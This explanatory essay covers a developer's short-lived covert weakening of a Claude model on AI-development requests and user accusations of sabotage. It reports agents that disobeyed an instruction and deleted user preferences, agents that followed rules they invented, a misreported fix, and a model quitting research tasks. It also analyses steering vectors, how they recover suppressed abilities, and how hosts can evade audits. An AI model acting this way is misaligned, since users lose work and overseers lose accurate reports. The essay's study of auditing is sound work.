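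Testing the model in the configuration that will be served shows what customers can do with it, but not what someone could do with stolen or openly released weights. That person could remove the vectors, add others or fine-tune the model. The relevant measure of that risk is the highest score that testers can obtain by any method, even in a configuration that nobody plans to serve.

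## Hidden limits on AI-development work in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it was deliberately weakening one of its Claude models on certain requests without telling the users who made those requests. It named steering vectors as one of the methods. It withdrew the measure within two days, but the episode came up again in November, when users accused Claude of sabotaging their work.

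### What Anthropic announced

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the tests and safeguards for both models, the two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. One of these covered requests for help with building frontier language models, such as work on pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of specialised chips.

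Anthropic rewrote this part of the card on June 11, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had copied the original passage to his blog. In that passage, Anthropic stated that users would not see these safeguards, which would limit the model's effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT)" instead of sending the request to a different model.

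Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. PEFT trains a small set of weights, often additional ones that an operator can load for only some requests. The operator can also apply a steering vector to only some requests. All three methods therefore suit a company that wants to weaken a model on a few topics and keep it at full strength on the rest.

It is unclear which of the methods Anthropic used, because the passage lists them with "such as" and "or". Anthropic estimated that the measures together would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The passage gives no separate estimate for steering and no figure for how much worse the answers would become.

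The 0.03% is an average over all customers, so the rate could be much higher for the few that the measures were aimed at. Suppose that exactly 0.1% of organizations were affected and that each sent an average number of requests. They would send 0.1% of the traffic, and the measures would affect 30% of their requests. If they each sent ten times the average, as a company that trains models might, the measures would affect 3% of their requests.

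It is also unclear how well the measures would have worked. Modifying the prompt may have little effect, as when o3-mini was asked to play a fourth-grader. A vector meant to weaken work on training pipelines could also have harmed related skills, such as general programming.

### Weakening, rerouting and refusal

Anthropic could limit Fable 5 in three ways. It could weaken the model without telling the user, so that Fable 5 still answers but does worse. It could reroute the request to a different, less capable model. Or it could refuse the request, so that the user gets no answer and knows it.

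| Requests about | At launch, June 9 | After the change, June 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Visible rerouting | Visible rerouting or refusal |
| Biology and chemistry | Visible rerouting | Visible rerouting or refusal |
| Frontier AI development | Silent weakening | Visible rerouting or refusal |

According to the revised card, a request that triggers a safeguard in Anthropic's own apps goes to the latest Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at the time), and the user learns which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal by default, with a reason and a category, but can choose rerouting instead.

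Some reports confused these measures. Futurism described the hidden measure as quietly moving researchers to less powerful models, although Anthropic had ruled out switching models for these requests. The difference matters to users because a rerouted request is answered by Opus 4.8 at full capability, and anyone can test that model separately. Users have no way to look up whether a silently weakened Fable 5 is better or worse than Opus 4.8.

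Outsiders could also measure the effect of the visible safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the model's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers. None of these figures concerns steering. A tester could calculate them only because the system showed when a safeguard had intervened. If the system had weakened the same answers silently, the tester would have seen a lower score and might have mistaken it for the model's real ability.

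### Anthropic's reasons

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* recounts that on June 4, five days before the release, Anthropic published an essay on how much of its own research AI now performs and called for an option to slow AI development. The limits on Fable 5 followed from the same concern. In the card, Anthropic explains that it does not want to speed up other developers whose systems could be as risky as its own but less well safeguarded, though it is uncertain how severe these risks are. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that technical enforcement would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

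The passage gives these reasons for limiting the model but doesn't explain why the limits had to be hidden. Presumably Anthropic wanted to make them harder to get around. Users who see a refusal can reword the request until it gets through, but they may never try if they get a plausible but mediocre answer. However, Anthropic had announced the measure in a public document. Any rival developer who read it would have known to distrust Fable 5's answers on these topics, so the people most likely to be misled were those who hadn't read it.

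### What the critics objected to

Critics began protesting within hours, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected many of their objections for Fortune. Few disputed that Anthropic may restrict its own product. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology could be frustrating, but that Anthropic was within its power to impose them and consistent in doing so. He considered the hidden limits the damaging part.

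One complaint was that hidden limits corrupt research. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" about chip design to slow work that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. If an experiment fails because the assistant deliberately wrote mediocre code, a researcher may conclude that the idea was bad and drop it. The error could then spread to anyone who relies on that conclusion.

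Critics also complained that hidden limits deprive users of the chance to turn to another model or write the code themselves, as they could after a refusal. Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way, and Goldman reports a general feeling that a tool should either do what the user asks or refuse openly.

Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, feared that the limits would affect medical research. He imagined a model that helps with Alzheimer's disease but becomes "a bit dumb" at the AI part of the work. Anthropic had said that the measures would not affect the vast majority of coding work, and a medical project would not normally involve building a frontier language model. But any automatic detector makes mistakes, and users cannot report a false alarm if they never learn that the limits were applied.

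The remaining complaint concerned competition. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. He said this would increase the imbalance of power without stopping progress. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect told WIRED that Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify a monopoly.

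The card gives this complaint some support. It lists an investigation of a new steering direction among its examples of how Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5, and it still calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards" in the heading of another section. This does not show that the safety concern was a pretext, since slowing other developers would serve both safety and Anthropic's competitive interests. But Howard's objection does not depend on Anthropic's motive, because even a sincere safety measure would have left Anthropic with a research tool that its competitors lacked.

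The same document lists undermining research at other major AI developers as one of the risks a misaligned Claude might pose. Silently weakening Claude's answers would have had a similar effect, but on Anthropic's orders. A researcher at one of those companies who received a subtly bad answer could not have known whether the cause was a safeguard, a misaligned model, or an ordinary mistake.

### The reversal

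On June 10, Anthropic told WIRED that it would make the safeguards visible. It apologised in the statement, which Willison quotes, and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." In a similar statement to Fortune, it warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined its classifiers, the programs that detect restricted requests.

According to the card's list of changes for June 11, Anthropic changed the safeguards themselves as well as their description. After the change, requests about frontier AI development triggered the same rerouting or refusal as requests about cybersecurity. Anthropic also deleted a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguards, because it no longer applied. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also says the reversal came within 48 hours.

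Anthropic had dropped the concealment but kept the restriction. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to stop limiting such requests altogether.

### Limits trained into Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Fable 5.2 still reroutes requests about dangerous topics. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 answers blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1.

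Anthropic used a different method to limit help with AI development. It acknowledges training Fable 5.2 to be less capable at some work that could speed up that development, according to Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*, a Romanian report based on TechCrunch's coverage. Anthropic says in the model's documentation that ordinary coding is unaffected.

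Unlike the limit in June, a limit of this kind is present every time the model runs, not only for chosen requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, so the limit presumably affects Mythos 5.2 as well. This kind of limit also has no step where a classifier detects a request and can trigger a notice. Anthropic has disclosed the limit in general terms, but unless the model declines, a user who runs into it sees only a weaker answer.

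Anthropic's acknowledgement does not make clear whether the model lost the ability or only stopped showing it. Models treated with RMU kept much of the targeted knowledge but stopped showing it.

*Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) cites the new system card's finding that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. The figure alone does not show why the model quit, though a user might well experience the quitting as sabotage. Possible causes include the trained limit and excessive caution.

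### The accusations of November

According to KIberblick's German report *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), the accusations spread from a post on X on November 24. Pietro Schirano, a startup founder, claimed that Claude sabotaged AI research at every stage and only called the problem a mistake when confronted. He built a tool, DoNotSabotage, to keep his work away from Claude. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn't Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes evidence that two other users published.

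Astropulse, who makes image models for pixel art, compared a model built with Claude's help to one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The first still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while the second produced clean ones after 4,000. He said that Claude had ignored his instructions, slowed his training runs and built something other than what it described. The images show that the first project went badly, but a single attempt with each assistant cannot distinguish sabotage from a poor early design choice. A pixel-art model is also very different from the frontier language models that the June measures targeted.

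Jake Kozloski, head of the matchmaking company Keeper, had more detailed records. He first asked Gemini to check whether Claude had sabotaged his company's code, which was a leading question. According to Gemini's response, Claude had added rules to ignore members' preferences about skin tone and had deliberately damaged a model for estimating IQ. Kozloski then published a timeline drawn from work logs, messages and code history.

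In that timeline, Keeper's machine-learning lead decided on October 20 to keep every preference about looks unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within 90 minutes, two of Claude's helper agents had set aside ethnicity and skin tone by default. On October 22, Claude told an engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay. A review agent then recommended leaving the decision to a person, but another agent deleted the preferences. Claude reported that it had fixed "two real problems". Keeper says about 6.5% of members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

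If the records are accurate, Claude disobeyed an instruction and gave a false account of its work, which is serious whatever the cause. But Gemini summarised the timeline and Keeper redacted the exhibits, so outsiders cannot check all of it. The records are also not enough to tell what Anthropic trained Claude to do. The same rule deleted preferences about features that Keeper's model does not track, such as freckles, which suggests a clumsy filter at least as much as a moral objection. The code history lists Opus 5.5 as co-author. Most of these events happened before Fable 5.2 came out, so its training changes cannot explain them.

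### Anthropic's denial

Edwin Arbus, a member of Anthropic's communications team, replied on X on the night before November 28. According to KIberblick, he wrote on the company's behalf, but Anthropic had issued no formal statement. He denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work or that it degrades answers about AI research while serving the model. He said it had done the latter only in the first two days after Fable 5's launch, and called that a mistake.

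This matches the dates in the system card. The original card described a deliberate policy, but Clubic's *Claude saboterait-il volontairement certaines tâches ?* presents the June episode as a technical problem that Anthropic fixed in two days.

According to the fuller account of his argument in Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, Arbus attributed the reported behaviour to excessive caution, in which Claude sticks to rules it made up during a long task. He said this also happened in Anthropic's own work and in models without Fable 5.2's training changes, such as Opus 5.5. The explanation fits the Keeper records well, since a helper agent there invented a rule that other agents followed, but it fits Astropulse's complaint about slow training runs less obviously.

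Arbus also said that some critics were relying on an outdated description of Fable 5. At least one news report, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks*, presented the hidden measures as current on November 27, more than five months after Anthropic had withdrawn them.

Several users had treated Claude's apologies as confessions. Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, pointed out that a chatbot will usually apologise under pressure even when its original choice was right, so an apology is hardly evidence of intent. He still thought Anthropic had lost the trust of many people working at the frontier of AI, and cited the limits that Anthropic acknowledges in Fable 5.2.

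## The dual-use argument, premise by premise

When Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5 without notifying users, it named steering vectors among its possible methods. A developer could use the same technique to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon. The dual-use argument is that control over a model's competence needs its own safeguards because the same technique can protect or mislead people, it requires few resources, and outsiders cannot see it.

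### One edit with opposite uses

The simplest support for the first premise is arithmetic. If subtracting αv weakens a skill, adding αv pushes the activation the other way, so anyone who has the protective vector also has its opposite. Tan and colleagues cite an experiment by Konrad and colleagues (2026) that comes close to this. It recovered ability hidden behind a password by removing one coordinate of the activations over a band of layers, or by reflecting it:

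h' = h − 2(h·v)v

If h = (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the coordinate of h along v is 0.4. Reflecting h changes that coordinate to −0.4 and gives (1.52, −1.64).

However, reversing a harmful vector does not necessarily produce a helpful one. On standard boards, Karvonen's chess vector weakened play in one direction far more than it strengthened play in the other. Someone who wants a suppressed skill back also doesn't need to reverse the vector, because leaving it out restores the original model.

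The premise still holds, because protecting people and misleading them often require steering the model in the same direction. Suppose a vector suppresses a model's knowledge of viruses. A developer who adds it to the public model makes that model safer. A developer who adds it only while a government tests the model hides dangerous knowledge. A host who adds it only to one vaccine company's requests sabotages that company. All three use the same vector at the same strength, but they differ in who receives the weakened model and whether those people know it is weakened. A rule about which vectors people may build would therefore fail to address most of the problem.

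### What a vector costs to run

The feed-forward part of a layer ends by multiplying its intermediate values a by a matrix W and adding a fixed vector b, called the bias. If an operator also adds αv to the output at every token, then

Wa + b + αv = Wa + (b + αv)

The operator can therefore store b + αv as the new bias and delete the steering code. With b = (0.1, −0.3), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = −2, the new bias is (−1.1, −1.9). The altered model then runs the same number of operations as the original. In a model the size of Llama 2-7B, the vector has 4,096 numbers, fewer than one per million weights. Llama models have no bias at this point, so the operator would have to add one, which would require negligible extra computation.

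This works only if the vector and its strength are the same at every token. Overwriting a coordinate does not qualify, because the size of the correction depends on the activation, and neither does a vector that is active for only some requests. Both edits need a little code in the serving system. The code for *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a paper on emotion in a speech model, keeps one row of 4,096 numbers per layer for each request in a batch. It adds each row to the layer's output, and a row of zeros leaves that request unsteered. A host could use the same design to weaken one customer's answers while serving the next customer normally.

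Steering takes little compute to run, but it can be hard to do well. Someone first has to find a vector that lowers one skill without lowering the others, and a limit on one topic also needs a detector for that topic.

### Who can add one

Access depends on who runs the model. Some customers buy through a relay, a service that passes their requests to models run by other companies. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a relay can change the prompt or the sampling settings, or send the request to a cheaper model, without the customer seeing it.

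| Actor | What the actor controls | What the actor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Weights and serving system | Steer all requests or chosen ones, store a vector permanently, or serve a different configuration from the one tested |
| Company hosting an open-weight model | Its own copy and serving system | The same, but only for its own customers |
| Relay | Requests and routing | Change prompts or substitute another model, but not steer a model that someone else runs |
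| User running an open-weight model | A private copy | Add, remove or reverse vectors, fine-tune the model, and share the altered copy |
| Ordinary customer | The text of requests and some settings | Write better prompts or sample more answers, but not steer |

An insider can also act without the company's permission. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok on X. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update. An employee with access to the model's internals could add a vector instead of altering the prompt.

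Nearly everyone who can add a vector to a model's activations can also fine-tune the model, replace it or rewrite its prompts. The premise about cost and access is therefore true, but it gives little reason to regulate steering separately from those methods.

### Strengthening a model for misuse

A vector averaged from a model's own activations cannot give the model knowledge of virology that it never learned. This limit is less reassuring when a safeguard was hiding the ability, because activation edits have already recovered hidden ability from RMU models and from many sandbagging model organisms.

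To judge the danger, one has to compare steering with the other methods available to the same person:

added risk = best performance with steering available − best performance without it

By this measure, the added risk is probably small. People who can steer a model can usually fine-tune it too, and fine-tuning worked on circuit-broken models, where steering largely failed. Ordinary customers can only improve their prompts, but that often works better than steering.

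Steering may still make misuse easier. Computing a difference of means only requires running the model, whereas fine-tuning also needs memory for gradients, so someone with modest hardware might be able to steer a model that is too large for them to train. A vector is also a small file that one person can compute and many can download, and some vectors work in related models. Steering could therefore give more people access to a hidden ability without raising the best performance a skilled attacker can get.

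### Weakening a model without telling the user

The main argument for concealment is that people are less likely to get around a limit they don't notice. This was presumably the reasoning behind Anthropic's brief policy. A defender of such a policy could add that users learn enough from a public notice that the model performs worse on certain topics, even if they aren't told which answers are affected.

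Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that undisclosed changes break an "implicit contract" with the user even when the provider means no harm. They wrote about hosts that secretly swap one model for another, but their reasons also apply to steering. A secret change makes products built on the model unreliable and, as Anthropic's critics also argued, can invalidate research. Chauvin and colleagues take the stricter position that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, whatever its cause.

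The dual-use argument depends heavily on how many innocent users a hidden limit affects. As an invented example, suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it flags 90 malicious ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 92% of the weakened answers go to people who did nothing wrong.

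These people could work around a visible refusal, but not a limit they don't know about. Concealment is therefore easiest to defend when the possible harm is extreme, as with biological weapons, and an open refusal would fail to prevent it. It is much harder to defend for topics such as AI development, where most requests come from people doing legitimate work. A general notice that the model's competence may be limited reduces the deception, but someone whose experiment fails still can't tell from the notice whether the model caused the failure.

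### What outsiders can detect

The text of a single answer does not reveal a vector. An auditor can, however, collect many answers and test whether they come from the same distribution as answers from a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this by counting k, the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. They then compute

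average k between trusted answers + average k between suspect answers − 2 × average k across the two groups

If both groups come from the same model, answers match across groups about as often as within them, so the result is close to zero. A clearly positive result means the service is running something different.

In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied the test to 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang had co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, though the researchers did not share the work with the company before publication.

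A host can weaken the test by altering only some answers. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a full model with answers from a quantized one, which stores its weights with fewer digits to save money. When a fifth of the answers came from the quantized model, the test did no better than chance. Benchmarks are also poor at detecting such changes. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% when quantized. A host can also blame a lower score on its sampling temperature if it does not disclose that setting.

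Other methods test for changes over time. Chauvin and colleagues send a service the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the probabilities it returns for the most likely tokens. They then compare the average log-probabilities from two periods. They checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four providers about earlier cases, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

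Most services do not report probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect changes to these services' models using border inputs, prompts on which two tokens tie as the most likely next token. At the lowest temperature, the service alternates between the two tokens. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, and the service then returns only one of them. Over 23 days, this method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 services. Together AI recorded one of these changes in its public log, having replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

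Two papers from October 2026 return to the question of whether a service runs the advertised model. TokenRhythm Technologies, the company behind *API-TAIL* (2026), designed its test for hosts that substitute a cheaper model on a small share of requests. The auditor runs the advertised model privately and scores how surprising each answer is under it:

z = (surprise of the answer − expected surprise) / standard deviation

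Honest hosts use different sampling settings, which shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore chooses the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, then counts the answers with z above 3. Too many such answers suggest that another model wrote some of them.

Miao and colleagues instead ask a service to make simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour, and compare how often it picks each option with the frequencies recorded from the official service. Their test doesn't require access to the model's weights, so it also works on closed models. It uses 250 requests and costs less than five cents. It detected full substitution at high rates across 16 models.

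The table gives error rates for the other tests. AUC is the chance that a test scores an altered model higher than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing, all answers altered | Text and a trusted copy | 77.4% (median) | 5% |
| Model equality testing, 20% of answers altered | Text and a trusted copy | About 5% | 5% |
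| Log-probability tracking | Reported probabilities | AUC 0.915 | Depends on threshold |
| Border inputs | Text and earlier answers | AUC 0.90 | Depends on threshold |
| API-TAIL, 10% of answers substituted | Text and the advertised model's weights | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% |

The researchers tested different alterations, so the rows are not a ranking. For example, model equality testing had an AUC of only 0.670 on the small changes used to evaluate log-probability tracking.

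### Small changes and changes limited to one topic

These experiments used fine-tuned, quantized or substituted models, not steered ones. Their results suggest that an outsider could often detect a constant vector, because it alters the activations on every prompt. Tests with border inputs detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. Gao, Liang and Guestrin fine-tuned a model on programming examples and still detected the change more than half the time using Wikipedia passages.

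A weak vector might escape detection. Log-probability tracking was much worse at detecting LoRA, a form of PEFT that changed the weights hundreds to thousands of times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. API-TAIL is designed to ignore shifts that affect all answers alike, so it might mistake a mild constant vector for an honest change of settings. It also caught a close substitute only 7% of the time when the auditor used ordinary user settings and an older Qwen model from the developer's own platform replaced the advertised one on a quarter of requests.

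A vector that is active on only one topic is much harder to find. On every other topic, the steered model's answers have exactly the same distribution as before, so a statistical test of those answers will flag the steered model no more often than it falsely flags the original, however many samples it uses. For example, neither the prompt "x" nor a request to pick a colour will trigger a safeguard against chip design.

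Ordinary requests also rarely trigger such a safeguard. If a hidden limit affects 0.03% of traffic, as Anthropic estimated for its own, an audit of 200 randomly chosen requests has only a 6% chance of including an affected answer. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 10,000 requests, and a single affected answer still wouldn't prove anything by itself.

An auditor who suspects a particular topic can test it directly by asking the same questions at different hosts or on different dates. The auditor needs about 290 questions at each host or on each date to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Detecting a fall from 80% to 78% takes about 6,500. Auditors who search many topics also need a stricter threshold, since 50 tests at the 5% level produce two or three false alarms on average even if nothing has changed.

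A dishonest host can recognise familiar benchmark questions and answer them with the unaltered model, as both Cai and colleagues and Miao and colleagues warn. The developer of a closed model may run the only copy, so an auditor can only compare the model's answers across dates or customer accounts. If the developer has limited the model for everyone since its release, the auditor has no unaltered version to compare with.

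A detected difference does not reveal its cause either. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish a substituted model from a hidden prompt, an added tool or another change in the serving system. In 2025, bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. The premise that outsiders cannot detect steering is therefore too strong when a constant vector is applied to a service that someone monitors, but it is close to true when the vector is confined to a narrow topic.

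### Disclosure, verification and access

Cai and colleagues propose that providers voluntarily publish the exact version of each model they serve, including any quantization, and report token probabilities. But in 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that only two of nine hosts disclosed optimizations that change a model's outputs. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues could obtain probabilities from only 23% of the services they reached through OpenRouter, a large relay. For steering, useful disclosure would also cover what the vector is for and which requests it is applied to.

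Disclosure is more credible if someone can check it. One option is hardware that signs a record of the software and weights it has loaded. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced a small Llama model's total output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with one. The signature would expose a vector stored in a bias, because the altered weights would no longer match the published record. It would also expose separate steering code if the record covers the serving software. But the check would miss the weakening if the developer of a closed model published a record of an already weakened version, because the signature would match that record.

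Another option is to recompute individual answers. Adam Karvonen, who built the chess skill vector, later worked on this method with a team that included an Anthropic researcher. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider declares its model, settings and random seed. A verifier then runs the declared configuration on the same text and checks whether it would have chosen the same tokens. With honest providers, more than 98% of tokens match despite small numerical differences between machines. The method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

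This approach could help detect topic-specific steering because the verifier can check real answers on sensitive topics instead of sending special test prompts. An undeclared vector should cause mismatches if it is strong enough to change the model's choice of tokens, although the experiments did not test this. The verifier needs the weights, so for a closed model the developer would have to give them to an auditor it trusts.

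In a second version of the method, the provider sends compressed copies of its activations along with the answer, and two tokens are enough to detect the same quantization. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that activation records alone do not show how the provider produced the text. A dishonest provider could generate an answer with another model, run the advertised model on that text, and send the resulting activations.

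Tan and colleagues suggest that their account of sandbagging could help auditors design tests that intervene on activations, which requires access to the model's internals rather than just a text interface. Auditors could also check the serving code for conditions that switch a vector on. If the developer has stored the vector in an existing bias, inspecting the weights may not reveal it, because the altered numbers look like any other trained bias. The auditor would then need an earlier copy of the weights or the developer's log of the change.
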